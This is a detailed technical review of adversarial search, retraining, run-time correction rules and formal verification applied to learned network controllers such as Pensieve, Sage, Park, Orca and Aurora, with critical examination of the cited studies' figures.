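In *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train an adversary that generates network conditions in which a given protocol performs badly. They applied it to video streaming and congestion control. For video, such an adversary would set the throughput for the next stretch of time, let the streaming controller choose a chunk, and receive a reward that depends on how the download went. Over many simulated streams, it learns which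 throughput patterns make the controller perform badly. The controller doesn't change during this process, and the adversary doesn't need to know how the controller works.

How the adversary is rewarded makes a great difference. In the earlier example, the controller stays at 1.85 Mbps with 5 seconds of video in the buffer. An adversary could cut the connection for a minute and then restore it at 100 Mbps. Playback would freeze for 55 seconds and the chunk would score about −235, but none of the other five bitrates would have scored better. Or the adversary could slow the connection to 1.2 Mbps, where staying at 1.85 Mbps scored −3.2 and dropping to 1.2 Mbps scored 0.55. The controller would then score 3.7 points less than it could have.

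An adversary that minimises the controller's reward chooses the outage, from which an engineer learns nothing, while one that maximises regret chooses the slowdown. Hè and colleagues describe Gilad and colleagues' 2019 method as minimising raw reward, and criticise it for finding outages in which no policy can succeed, but that description seems to be wrong. Gilad and colleagues say they aimed to find conditions where a protocol does badly although good performance is feasible. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all five from the 2019 paper, says the earlier method looked for large deviations from optimality, using a model of what was optimal. If that model was poor, its estimate of the available performance would still be wrong.

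Pensieve actually makes the mistake in the slowdown example. Hè and colleagues ran their own search for avoidable losses and found that when bandwidth drops, Pensieve tends to choose bitrates the connection can't sustain.

Gilad and colleagues proposed two uses for the generated conditions. The designer of a hand-written protocol can study them and change the code. If the protocol is based on reinforcement learning, the designer can also train the policy further on them, since they are the cases it handles worst. Their workshop paper relied on simulation, and larger tests on real protocol code did not follow until 2026.

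### Hand-written protocols fail too

AdvNet is the direct successor to the 2019 work. It runs actual Linux code in an emulator, which passes real packets over an artificial link. The adversary chooses a series of bandwidths between 1 and 100 Mbps and delays between 5 and 100 milliseconds, along with a queue size. Ahmed and colleagues dropped the model of optimal behaviour for most tests and compared the target protocol with another real protocol instead. For a measure where higher is better, such as throughput, the adversary's score is

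(reference − target) ÷ larger of the two

If the reference protocol delivers 50 Mbps and the target delivers 10 Mbps, the score is 0.8. This objective also rules out pointless outages, since a dead link stops both protocols.

Ahmed and colleagues also replaced reinforcement learning with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most damaging sequences, recombines them and makes random changes. On average it beat purely random generation by 23%. Because emulated runs vary, the highest-scoring sequence out of hundreds usually scored that high partly by luck, and it does less damage when rerun. They therefore spent the last tenth of each search rerunning the 25 best candidates and dropping the weaker ones.

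They tested the 17 congestion controllers in the Linux kernel against one another in 544 combinations and found a damaging environment in 448. All 17 had some weakness. With throughput as the only goal, every search against BBR, a controller from Google, ended with a score above 0.8. The main cause was a bug in how the kernel handled packets that arrived out of order after a sudden drop in delay. The bug made the sender stop and wait, as if packets had gone missing. The search did not find the same bug in a newer kernel, though it found other conditions where BBR was slow.

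None of the 17 is learned, so these results aren't direct evidence about neural policies. But finding terrible network conditions for Pensieve or Sage doesn't show that neural networks are unusually fragile, because the same kind of search also finds them for code that has run in the Linux kernel for years.

### Learned and hand-written controllers under the same attack

In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds directly, using both threat models. The learned controllers were Orca, in which a neural policy periodically adjusts an ordinary congestion controller, and Canopy, a related design whose training includes formal checks of its behaviour. Both control the congestion window, which limits how much data can be in transit at once.

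In the false-readings test, the adversary altered the minimum round-trip time, which is the shortest time recorded between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement. Controllers use it to estimate the path's delay when no queue has formed. A controller designed to keep just enough data in flight to fill the path will send half as much if its estimate for a 20-millisecond path is 10 milliseconds. In the hostile-conditions test, the adversary instead set the link's bandwidth at each step, between 1 and 96 Mbps, and the readings stayed accurate.

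Chen and colleagues first gave the adversary the negative of the controllers' own reward. This adversary harmed the learned controllers mostly by lengthening queues, but it harmed BBR and Vegas (an older controller that responds to delay) by lowering their use of the link, which also shortened their queues. This made the results hard to compare. In the final version, the adversary had to lower bandwidth utilisation (the share of the link's capacity that the controller used) while keeping queueing delay at or above its normal level.

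The table gives the losses in percentage points of utilisation. The first column of losses shows the loss when readings are wrong by up to 50% in either direction, compared with correct readings. The second shows the loss on each controller's worst bandwidth trace, compared with its average on random traces. The last column, calculated from the same results, gives the largest amount by which each controller fell short of the best of the six on the same trace.

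| Controller | Type | False readings | Worst bandwidth trace | Shortfall from best controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | learned | 2.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Orca | learned | 7.7 | 12.1 | 10.4 |
| Vegas | hand-written | 10.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 |
| BBR | hand-written | 14.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Illinois | hand-written | not tested | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| CUBIC | hand-written | not tested | 18.8 | 15.2 |
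| LP | hand-written | not tested | 29.6 | 34.2 |

When the false readings were off by at most 5%, which is closer to ordinary measurement error, BBR lost 4.5 points and the other three controllers each lost less than one. Chen and colleagues conclude that learned controllers are generally more robust than hand-written ones. Their results support this for the controllers they tested, but the size of the margin depends on how it is calculated.

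Orca's lowest link use was 83.5%, on a trace that the adversary had built to hurt Illinois. None of the other five controllers used more than 85.4% on that trace, so most of the loss may have been unavoidable. On the trace built to hurt Orca, Orca used 85.5% of the link while Illinois used 95.8%. Measured against the best controller on the same trace, Orca and Illinois are almost equal. Vegas and LP do very badly by this measure, partly because Vegas gives up throughput to keep queues short and LP is a background protocol designed to give way to other traffic.

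Utilisation also doesn't measure delay. On the trace built against it, Orca's average queueing delay was 62 milliseconds, compared with 13 on random traces. Canopy had the longest queues of the four controllers in the false-readings test, even before the adversary acted. These queues may explain some of its apparent robustness, because a full queue keeps a link busy when bandwidth suddenly rises.

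The search did not find the worst trace for at least four of the six controllers, which did worse on a trace built for another controller than on their own. The losses in the table are therefore lower bounds on the worst possible losses within the limits Chen and colleagues set. To keep the traces plausible, they capped the average change in bandwidth from one step to the next at 48 Mbps. This cap is loose and excludes only the most extreme swings, since choosing every bandwidth at random between 1 and 96 Mbps would give an average change of about 32 Mbps. Nobody knows how often a real connection behaves like these traces.

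On the trace Chen and colleagues examined, Orca and Canopy changed their congestion windows far more sharply than the hand-written controllers, and those changes followed the available bandwidth more closely. Chen and colleagues had expected the learned controllers to do well because they adjusted more smoothly. The result suggests a tension between the two threat models: a controller that hardly responds to small changes in its readings is difficult to mislead, but may be slow to respond to a real change. The tension isn't absolute, since Canopy did well on both tests.

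Khilji and colleagues' results point the same way: they predicted that learned controllers would be more fragile, and most of those predictions failed. But two congestion controllers and three resource managers are a small sample, and both studies compared them with particular heuristics in artificial settings.

### Retraining on the worst cases

Adversarial retraining adds the generated conditions to the training data. Chen and colleagues continued training the finished Orca policy, choosing an adversarial trace 20% of the time and an ordinary one otherwise. They kept the reward and the network design the same.

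On the trace built against the original Orca, utilisation rose from 85.5% to 91.7% and queueing delay fell from 62 to 58 milliseconds. Utilisation barely changed on random traces and on recordings of real mobile networks. On the standard artificial traces, utilisation rose by one percentage point, but queueing delay rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues call this increase moderate, but an operator carrying video calls might disagree.

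The test also favours the retrained policy, because the trace was designed to attack its predecessor. A fairer test would train a new adversary against the retrained policy and measure how much damage it could do. Fixing one weakness can leave others in place or create new ones, so an operator would need to repeat the search and the retraining until new searches stopped finding large losses. Even then, the operator would have no proof that none remained.

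Hè and colleagues had less success when they retrained Sage. On a link with plenty of bandwidth and occasional packet loss, Sage had delivered 94% less than BBR. Further training on difficult conditions closed only part of that gap and made Sage worse on normal benchmarks. They attribute this to the policy using the same weights for every decision, so an update that makes it send more aggressively after packet loss also changes what it does on a healthy link. Four-fifths of Orca's training mix was ordinary traces, which may have protected it from a similar decline, but the two controllers differ in too many other ways to be sure.

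Network classifiers, which label traffic but do not control it, are a more encouraging example. Jin and Apostolaki (2025) generated altered traffic and report in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* that research-grade classifiers were "70.33% vulnerable" to it. They then improved the classifiers' robustness by 52.7% without reducing accuracy. Making a classifier robust is a simpler problem because its output doesn't change the next packet it receives the way a controller's action does.

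### Is it a security problem?

None of these studies reports an attack on a learned controller that was serving real users. Chen and colleagues treat adversarial bandwidth conditions as something that could occur naturally, without a deliberate attacker. They concede that falsifying a controller's readings would require strong access, such as control of the component that takes the measurements.

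Meier, Holterbach and colleagues (2019) take the threat more seriously in *(Self) Driving Under the Influence*. They worked out concrete attacks on several recently proposed data-driven network systems and called for careful study of defences. They begin with the "blue boxes" of the 1960s, which let people make free telephone calls by playing the network's own control tones down the line. This is a good precedent because the telephone network accepted control signals on a channel that any caller could reach, and people exploited it for years. It also shows that the problem is older than machine learning. Hand-written congestion controllers have a similar weakness, since a dishonest receiver can send misleading acknowledgements that distort the sender's estimate of network conditions.

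The attackers in the experiments are also much stronger than most real ones would be. The bandwidth adversary in CCLab watches the network at every step and sets the capacity of the whole link. Someone with that much control over a viewer's connection could ruin the video by cutting the connection, without studying the controller. A competing flow can take up only part of the capacity, and must send traffic of its own to do so. An attack on the policy makes sense mainly when a small effort does disproportionate damage, or when the attacker gains something. Zangooei and colleagues mention one such case, in which minor changes to the input win someone a disproportionate share of resources. That would be a real motive in a shared cluster or on a crowded link.

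The lack of a known attack is only weak evidence that learned controllers are safe. Operators run few of them, so attackers have had few targets. An attack could also go unnoticed, because a viewer whose video freezes will blame the connection. An operator investigating the complaint would probably blame it too, unless it had kept the controller's inputs and could replay them with another policy.

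## Sage, Pensieve and Park: measuring avoidable worst-case loss

Chen and colleagues describe Sage as a congestion controller that learned its policy from records of many hand-written controllers at work. In *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023) tested Sage extensively on the internet and in controlled environments and concluded that it had learned a better policy than the leading alternatives. However, on a fast link that intermittently drops packets, Sage delivers 94% less data than BBR. Sage's lost throughput was avoidable, since BBR performs well on the same link.

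Hè and colleagues built ReGuard to find such cases automatically. It searches for conditions in which a learned controller does badly but another policy would do well, and turns the failures into simple rules that correct the controller while it runs. They applied it to Sage, Pensieve and Park. Park is a learned load balancer that sends each arriving job to one of ten servers running at different speeds.

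### Regret as the target

ReGuard scores each scenario by the controller's regret:

R(e) = J(best reference; e) − J(controller; e)

A scenario e is a complete sequence of conditions, such as a link's bandwidth in each interval. J is the total reward a policy earns in that scenario, and the best reference is the policy in a chosen comparison group that earns the most.

Low reward alone is the wrong target because the surest way to produce it is to cut the connection, as in the earlier streaming example. R is then zero because the reference does no better than the controller.

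For Sage, the reward in each interval is

0.60 × rate + 0.25 × delay − 0.15 × loss

where rate is the share of the link's capacity that the controller delivers, delay is the round-trip time of the empty path divided by the current round-trip time, and loss is the lost data as a share of capacity. Suppose BBR delivers 90% of capacity and its queue makes the round trip a quarter longer. Leaving out the small loss term, BBR scores 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.74. If Sage delivers 94% less, or 5.4% of capacity, and has no queue at all, it scores 0.03 + 0.25 = 0.28. The regret is 0.46, which is 62% of BBR's score. That is a good deal less than 94%, because the formula gives Sage credit for short queues even when they are short only because it sends almost nothing.

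### Searching for the worst avoidable loss

ReGuard puts one search inside another. The outer search trains an adversary by reinforcement learning, much as Gilad and colleagues did in 2019. At each step, the adversary observes the state the controller has reached and sets the next part of the scenario. For Sage, it sets the link's bandwidth in the next interval, and in some versions also its packet loss and delay. For Pensieve, it sets the bandwidth during the next chunk, and for Park, the size and arrival time of the next job. The adversary's reward is the regret, and the controller's weights stay fixed.

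The inner search finds the best reference for the same scenario. For Sage, ReGuard runs BBR, CUBIC and NewReno (an older hand-written controller) and takes the highest score. One reference would not be enough because, as *Mutant* (Pappone, Sacco and Esposito) points out, existing protocols each do well in some conditions and poorly in others. CUBIC, for example, treats every lost packet as a sign of congestion and slows down, so random losses hurt it too. *GENET* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) looked for conditions in which a hand-written rule beats a learned controller. With CUBIC as the rule, the learned controller rarely fell behind it as random loss increased. If CUBIC were the only reference for Sage, the 94% shortfall might be blamed on a difficult link.

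Park's references are three simple rules, which send each job to the server that will finish it soonest, the one with the shortest queue, or the fastest one. ReGuard starts all of them from the same snapshot of the cluster and gives them the same jobs.

For Pensieve, ReGuard uses exhaustive search instead of a portfolio of heuristics. Given the bandwidths the adversary has chosen, it tries every possible sequence of bitrates for the next few chunks and keeps the best. It looks only a few chunks ahead because, with six bitrates, five chunks have 7,776 possible sequences, while a whole video of 48 chunks has more than 10³⁷.

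This makes Pensieve's reference much harder to match than the other two. An operator could install BBR, but no real controller knows the bandwidth of the next few chunks in advance. Some of Pensieve's regret therefore comes from not knowing future bandwidth. Xia and colleagues showed how much this can distort a search. They compared two sets of bandwidth traces, and their streaming policy fell further short of the optimum on the first, where changes in bandwidth were smaller but more frequent. Training on the first set barely helped there and made the policy worse on the second, but training on the second improved both. A hand-written rule did no better than the learned policy on the first set.

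ReGuard limits the adversary to a family of scenarios that the operator defines. The adversary can change only the network or the workload, not the controller's readings, so the readings stay physically consistent and the scenarios are possible. To compare policies fairly in Sage's emulator, ReGuard gives each policy its own copy of the link, applies each change to all copies at the same moment, and discards a step if the copies fall out of sync. Whether the scenarios are likely depends on how tightly the operator limits them.

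### A guarantee that runs one way

The adversary may fail to find the worst scenario, and the reference may fall short of the best policy. Let R̂ be the regret measured against the reference that ReGuard actually uses, ẽ the scenario it finds, and e* the scenario with the largest true regret. The guarantee is then a chain of three inequalities:

R(ẽ) ≥ R̂(ẽ) ≥ R̂(e*) − ε ≥ R(e*) − δ(e*) − ε

The first inequality holds because a weaker reference can only lower the measured regret. The second defines the search error ε, the most by which the search falls short of the largest measurable regret. The third defines the reference error δ(e*), the most by which the practical reference can fall short of the best one in the true worst scenario. The regret that ReGuard finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst case within the permitted family, and is at most ε + δ(e*) below it.

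Suppose the reference earns 80 points in the scenario that ReGuard finds, and the controller earns 30. The worst-case regret is then at least 50. If the search error were at most 10 and the reference error at most 5, the regret would also be at most 65. But measuring the search error requires knowing the worst scenario, and measuring the reference error requires knowing the best policy. ReGuard can only approximate these, so in practice the operator knows only the lower bound of 50. Hè and colleagues say that the theorem is conditional and that they don't claim their search always meets its condition.

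The result can prove that a serious failure exists, at least in the simulator, but it cannot rule out a worse one. Hè and colleagues call it a certificate, though operators usually want a certificate that rules out serious failures. That would take a formal proof covering every input in a range, which researchers have attempted for simpler congestion controllers.

### The size of the gaps

Hè and colleagues first measured each controller's regret in ordinary conditions. They tested Sage on the internet paths and mobile-network recordings from its original training and testing, Pensieve on 800 recordings of American broadband and Norwegian mobile connections, and Park on 200 workloads of five kinds. They then compared ReGuard with four other ways of finding hard scenarios: random choice, Gilad and colleagues' method, Xia and colleagues' search, and Indago, which learns to predict failures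 from a controller's training episodes.

| Controller | Ordinary conditions | Best rival search | ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.7% | 40.7% (random) | 63.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 7.1% (Gilad and colleagues) | 43.5% |
| Pensieve | 12 points | 10,000 points (random) | 69,000 points |

The percentages are average gaps relative to the reference's score. For Pensieve, Hè and colleagues averaged the logarithm of the gap, and the table converts the result back to points of reward. The abstract of the paper's second version gives losses of 43% to 64% for all three controllers, but that range fits only Sage and Park. The abstract also lists ReGuard's gaps as "57% to 6 times larger" than the best rival's, which again fits only Sage and Park. The ratios in the results section are 1.6 for Sage, 6.2 for Park and about 7 for Pensieve, which match the table.

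Park's reward depends on how long jobs spend in the system, so a gap of 43.5% probably means that jobs together spent 43.5% more time there than under the best simple rule. This reading fits the largest gap, 204%, which would be impossible if the figure were a share of achievable performance.

Random choice was the best of the competing methods for two of the three controllers. For Pensieve, it found gaps about 500 times as large as those found by the three purpose-built methods, which were all below 20 points. A likely reason is that random choice covers the whole permitted range, including bandwidths close to zero. Hè and colleagues may also have weakened Gilad and colleagues' method if they implemented it as they describe it, as a search for low reward rather than high regret.

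Bandwidths close to zero also explain much of Pensieve's enormous figure. The largest bitrate mismatch came when Pensieve chose 4.3 Mbps and the reference chose 0.3 Mbps on a link that delivered 0.001 Mbps. If chunks last four seconds, the smaller one takes 20 minutes to arrive and the larger one takes 4 hours and 47 minutes. At 4.3 points per second of stall, the extra delay lowers Pensieve's score by nearly 69,000 points, as much as the average gap in the table, even though no viewer would wait for either chunk. Regret excludes complete outages, in which every choice scores the same, but it still includes near-outages, in which the formula gives great weight to a choice that makes no practical difference.

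Pensieve does have a real fault in these conditions. In 21% of its decisions it chose a higher bitrate than the reference, averaging 1.07 Mbps against the reference's 0.31. It kept requesting large chunks after several recent downloads had been extremely slow. An operator should take that seriously, but the figure of 69,000 is a poor measure of how much it would harm real viewers.

Sage's gap reflects less extreme conditions. In one run, the link dropped from 150 to 5 Mbps, and Sage cut its congestion window from 261 packets to 11. Sage took more than nine seconds to get back to half its earlier window, while BBR took 50 milliseconds and reached 1,342 packets within a tenth of a second. Hè and colleagues count this quick recovery in BBR's favour, but 1,342 packets would take about three seconds to cross a 5 Mbps link. If the link was still slow, filling that window would have caused a long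 queue or heavy losses. Better evidence of Sage's slow recovery comes from the end of the longest slow period, when the link returned to 150 Mbps. BBR's window was above 1,000 packets within a second, while Sage's took almost two seconds to pass 100.

Park's failure is the easiest to recognise as a mistake. When most jobs were small, Park sent 76% of jobs to server 1, one of the slow ones, compared with 6% under ordinary workloads. At least one fast server was idle at 98% of those decisions. Under the same workload, a rule that picks the server expected to finish soonest sent 81% of jobs to the fast servers. Testing on ordinary workloads would probably not reveal this failure, because Park performs within 0.3% of the best simple rule on them.

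### From failures to rules

A bad run does not show which decisions caused it. ReGuard therefore compares what the controller did with what the reference did, state by state, and gives each state one of three labels. "Back off" means the controller was too aggressive, and "push harder" means it was too cautious. ReGuard uses "abstain" when the regret is small, the reference isn't reliably better, or the right correction is unclear.

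A rule-learning program then looks for simple rules that predict these labels, using percentiles of each measurement in ordinary conditions. A rule might check whether the buffer is lower than in 90% of ordinary readings, and combine that with a few similar tests. One of the rules for Sage is to send faster if packet loss has just risen to a level rarely seen in ordinary conditions, the round-trip time is still low, and the delivery rate has fallen into its lowest tenth. Losses without a growing queue often mean that the link is dropping packets at random, in which case slowing down doesn't help.

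The corrections are small. For Sage, a rule moves the controller's output up or down by a fixed step and keeps it within the legal range. For Pensieve, the rules set a lowest and a highest bitrate, and for Park, they set which servers the controller may use. If the controller's choice falls outside those limits, ReGuard takes the permitted option that the controller rates highest. When no rule applies, the controller acts as before. The reference policies don't run during use, so the checks need little computation. Sage must decide every 10 milliseconds, and adding the rules raised the portion of that time it uses from 41% to about 50% at most.

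An engineer can read such a rule and disagree with it, which is a considerable advantage over a change to a network's weights. The rule for Sage, for example, is questionable when a router has very little queue space. Such a router can drop packets because of real congestion while the round-trip time hardly rises, and the rule would then make Sage send more into a link that is already full. ReGuard's search varied bandwidth, loss and delay but not queue size, so it may well have missed this case. Unfamiliar queues have been a problem for another learned congestion controller, built by Xia and colleagues. It did worse than the hand-written alternatives on one of the real network paths they tested because the queue was deeper than any in its training.

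Hè and colleagues tested the first set of rules on scenarios that came from the same search but were not used to learn the rules. The rules removed 85% of the gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park. The results varied more on scenarios that other methods had found. The rules removed 90% of the gap for Sage on Gilad and colleagues' scenarios, but only 36% for Park and 22% for Pensieve on Indago's scenarios.

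A tougher test is to search for failures again with the rules in place, which ReGuard does in rounds. After each search, it adds the new failures to the old ones and relearns all the rules from the combined set, so that it doesn't accumulate contradictory patches.

| Controller | Before any rules | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Ordinary conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 63.8% | 15.3% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
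| Park | 33.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Pensieve | 69,000 points | 85 points | 17 points | 17 points | 12 points |

This is much better evidence than replaying old failures, which is how Chen and colleagues tested their retrained version of Orca, but it still depends on the quality of each new search. Park's gap before any rules was 33.5% in this experiment and 43.5% in the first one. If both searches covered the same scenarios, the later one typically found failures that were 10 percentage points milder, and we can't tell how much the round 3 search missed.

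### Rules or retraining

The obvious alternative is to train the controller on the hard cases. Genet, the method of Xia and colleagues, does this with a curriculum, meaning that it changes the mix of training conditions as the controller improves. For each possible setting p of the simulator, such as a range of bandwidths and queue lengths, it estimates

Gap(p) = R(rule; p) − R(controller; p)

where R is a policy's average reward over ten environments generated with that setting, and the rule is an ordinary heuristic such as BBR. Trying every setting would take too long. Genet uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the gaps measured so far and uses it to choose the next setting to try. After 15 tries it adds the setting with the largest gap to the training mix, gives it 30% of the new mix, trains the controller further and searches again.

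The reasoning is that if a rule succeeds where the controller fails, there is something to learn, whereas a setting where both fail may simply be hard. In simulation, controllers trained with Genet earned 8% to 25% more reward for video streaming, 14% to 24% more for congestion control and 15% more for load balancing than controllers trained on random conditions. However, Xia and colleagues aimed for good performance across a wide range of conditions and don't promise that the controllers will withstand an adversary.

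Hè and colleagues compared their rules with Genet and with fine-tuning, which continues training on the hard scenarios. Retraining often made the controllers worse in ordinary conditions. In the worst cases, it increased the ordinary gap by 24% for Pensieve, by 81% for Park and roughly fifteenfold for Sage. The rules reduced it by 19% for Pensieve, 36% for Park and 33% for Sage.

The effect of retraining on ordinary performance varied more than these percentages suggest. If the ordinary gaps are on the same scale as in the first experiment, an 81% increase takes Park's gap from 0.3% to about 0.5%, which hardly matters, but a fifteenfold increase takes Sage's from under 2% to about 25%, which operators would not accept.

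The experiment may also have put retraining at a disadvantage. Each time Genet gives a new setting 30% of the training mix, everything already there shrinks to 70% of its former share. Xia and colleagues stop after nine changes, partly to keep the controller from forgetting the original conditions. They estimate that these conditions still make up about 10% of training at that point, though multiplying by 0.7 nine times gives only 4%. Hè and colleagues ran Genet for 20 rounds to give it a better chance. If they used the same 30% setting, the original conditions would have ended up with less than 0.1% of the mix, so some forgetting would be unsurprising.

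Sage was at a different disadvantage because Hè and colleagues fine-tuned it on records of its own behaviour in the hard scenarios. Those records contain many of Sage's mistakes but not the better decisions that BBR made in the same conditions and that ReGuard used to write its rules. Sage originally learned from other controllers, so adding BBR's records to its training data would have been natural.

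Rules still have a practical advantage over retraining, even when it is done well. They leave the controller's behaviour unchanged wherever they don't apply, and an operator can remove a bad rule without touching the rest. In that respect they resemble the run-time guardrails that researchers have proposed for operating-system kernels, except that rules adjust a decision instead of handing control to a fallback. Their thresholds need updating, though, because a reading in the lowest tenth of last year's traffic may be normal after a new group of customers arrives.

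### Simulators and single flows

The results for Sage come from real congestion-control code sending packets over an emulated link, while those for Pensieve and Park come from simulators that reduce a download or a job to a few lines of arithmetic. A gap found in a simulator may not exist on a real system, and the search can only find failures that the simulator can represent. The size of a gap also does not indicate how often it would occur. An operator with recordings of its own traffic could at least check how often the rules would have applied.

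Hè and colleagues also leave fairness between several flows to later work. Their reward for Sage measures only its own throughput, delay and loss, so a correction that takes bandwidth from another user's connection counts simply as an improvement. The rules quoted for Sage all make it send more aggressively. That may be just what it needs on a private link, but on a crowded one it could take bandwidth from other connections.

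## Congestion control: proving properties of a neural policy

A search such as ReGuard can find a link on which a controller fails badly, but it can't rule out a worse one. Formal verification tries to do so by proving that a property, meaning a precise statement about a program's behaviour, holds for every input in a stated range. A machine-checked proof of this kind is called a certificate. Learned congestion controllers are good candidates for verification because their networks are fairly small and their inputs are meaningful measurements, unlike raw pixels (Amir, Schapira and Katz, *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

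A sender on the internet doesn't know how fast the path to the receiver is or how many other senders share it. It has to judge both from acknowledgements that come back a round trip later. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast makes packets queue at the slowest link, which increases delay and eventually overflows the queue. CUBIC keeps enlarging its congestion window until a lost packet makes it slow down.

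### Aurora and Orca

Aurora replaces the whole rule with a neural network. In the version that Amir and colleagues studied, the network receives three measurements for each of its last ten decisions:

- the latency gradient, or whether delay is rising or falling
- the latency ratio, which is the current delay divided by the lowest delay seen so far
- the sending ratio, which is the rate at which packets leave the sender divided by the rate at which they arrive.

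Low values of all three indicate a healthy link. From these 30 numbers the network computes a single output, a, which changes the sending rate as follows:

new rate = old rate × (1 + αa) if a is zero or positive

new rate = old rate ÷ (1 − αa) if a is negative

The constant α sets the step size. If α were 0.1, an output of 0.5 would raise the rate by 5%, and an output of −0.5 would divide it by 1.05.

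Orca leaves CUBIC in place and corrects its window at intervals. Its neural network looks at throughput, loss, queueing delay and a few other measurements and sets

window = 2^(2a) × CUBIC's window

where a lies between −1 and 1. The network can therefore shrink CUBIC's window to a quarter or enlarge it fourfold.

Orca can be unsafe even though it builds on a trusted rule, CUBIC. In one test in *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), CUBIC proposed a window of more than 100 packets on a link with little delay, but Orca's neural network kept reducing it to below 50, leaving much of the link unused for a long stretch.

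### How a proof about a network works

Consider a toy controller with two inputs, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1: queueing delay x₁ and packet loss x₂. It has one hidden unit,

h = max(0, −2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5)

and its output is h − 0.4. The output is the fraction by which the window changes, so −0.1 means a cut of 10%. Suppose an operator wants to prove that the window always shrinks when delay is between 0.1 and 0.3 and loss is between 0 and 0.1.

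Testing can't settle this, because the range contains infinitely many pairs of readings. Interval propagation instead passes the whole range through the network at once:

- −2x₁ lies in [−0.6, −0.2]
- −x₂ lies in [−0.1, 0]
- −2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 lies in [−0.2, 0.3]
- h lies in [0, 0.3], because the maximum replaces negative values with zero
- h − 0.4 lies in [−0.4, −0.1]

Every possible output is negative, so the window always shrinks. A real network needs the same arithmetic for each unit in each layer.

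Intervals can also be much too wide. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, x) is always zero, but when x is between 0 and 1, interval propagation treats the two terms as if they could vary separately and subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] to get [−1, 1]. An operator using this method couldn't prove that the output never exceeds 0.1, although it never does. A failed interval proof therefore doesn't show that the controller misbehaves, although a successful one is reliable.

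One remedy is to cut the input range into pieces. Two halves tighten the bound to [−0.5, 0.5], and ten pieces tighten it to [−0.1, 0.1], which is enough for the proof. But cutting each of nine inputs into ten pieces produces a billion boxes.

An exact solver keeps track of the fact that both terms depend on the same x. It treats each hidden unit as having two cases, one in which it outputs zero and one in which it passes its input through. When x is between 0 and 1, both units pass it through, and x − x is exactly zero. The difficulty is the number of cases. The Aurora network that Amir and colleagues checked has 48 hidden units, which could combine in 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, ways. (A decision tree is easier to check because each of its decisions follows a short list of comparisons.)

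Solvers avoid most of these combinations by first using intervals to find units that can only be in one case. Branch-and-bound methods also calculate rough bounds, discard every region where those bounds prove the property, and divide up only the rest. Either way, the solver looks for an input that breaks the property. It may find one, called a counterexample, or prove that none exists. If it runs out of time first, the operator still doesn't know whether the property holds.

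### Early proofs about Aurora

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presented whiRL, a system that applied these solvers to learned controllers for congestion control, video streaming and job scheduling. It could guarantee that the controllers met some natural requirements, and it found specific scenarios in which they broke others.

Aurora violated a requirement that it not lower its sending rate in the next decision after a run of excellent conditions, with no loss and almost no queueing. This requirement is a safety property because it forbids something bad. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as Aurora raising its rate if excellent conditions persist.

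Liveness is harder to check because it concerns a sequence of decisions. whiRL examined k decisions by joining k copies of the network and searching for a violation within those steps. This could find failures, but Amir and colleagues report that it couldn't prove properties of practical importance without strong assumptions. One such assumption is that a run ends after very few steps, but real connections last much longer.

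Their follow-up, whiRL 2.0, added k-induction. For the liveness property, the solver looks for k consecutive decisions, starting from any state, during which conditions stay excellent and Aurora never raises its rate. If no such sequence exists, Aurora must eventually raise its rate when conditions stay excellent, because an endless run without an increase would contain such a sequence. With k = 2, the proof took a few seconds. Amir and colleagues also proved that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if poor conditions persist. That proof needed k = 5 and took about four and a half hours on a six-core desktop computer.

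These two results cover connections of any length, but they are weaker than they may seem. With k = 2, at least one of every two decisions in excellent conditions is an increase. A controller that alternately cut its rate by 5% and raised it by 1% would meet this condition, but after 100 such pairs it would be sending at less than 2% of its original rate. Amir and colleagues partly addressed this weakness by using the solver to find a limit on how far a single decision can cut the rate in those conditions.

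In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) give a more alarming account of whiRL's original finding, saying that Aurora would keep cutting its rate to the minimum and stay there despite excellent conditions. This is hard to reconcile with the later proof, unless the two results concern different trained networks or define excellent conditions differently. Schapira and Katz worked on both versions of whiRL, so their description of the failure as a wrong next decision is probably safer to rely on.

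### Canopy: proofs during training

Trying to prove a property after training can turn up a counterexample with no obvious way to fix the network. Canopy addresses this by checking Orca's network at every training step. Its designers first called it C3, the name Yang and colleagues used in 2024. It is one of the two learned controllers that Chen and colleagues attacked in CCLab.

They trained separate versions for two requirements. The first, which they call the performance property, is that the window must not grow if queueing delay has been in the top quarter of its scale over the last few steps, and must not shrink if the delay has been in the bottom quarter. The second, a form of input robustness, is that an error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

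Yang and colleagues use interval propagation because it is fast enough to run during training. A simple pass or fail would give the network little to learn from, since almost every early version would fail, so they score how much of the output interval lies where the property allows. Suppose the window must not grow, and the interval for its change is [−6, 2] packets. Six of the interval's eight units are allowed, so the score is 0.75. An interval of [−6, −1] scores 1, and the property is then proved for that range. Training maximises

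0.75 × Orca's usual reward + 0.25 × the verifier's score

Without the second term, ordinary Orca's verifier score fell as its reward rose, so training was moving it away from a policy whose properties could be proved.

Yang and colleagues ran Canopy and Orca on 22 network traces. At each decision, they divided the relevant range of delays into 50 pieces and tried to prove the property on each piece. When delay was high, they proved it on an average of 54% to 69% of the pieces for Canopy and 24% to 44% for Orca. When delay was low, they proved it on 67% to 75% for Canopy and 14% to 43% for Orca.

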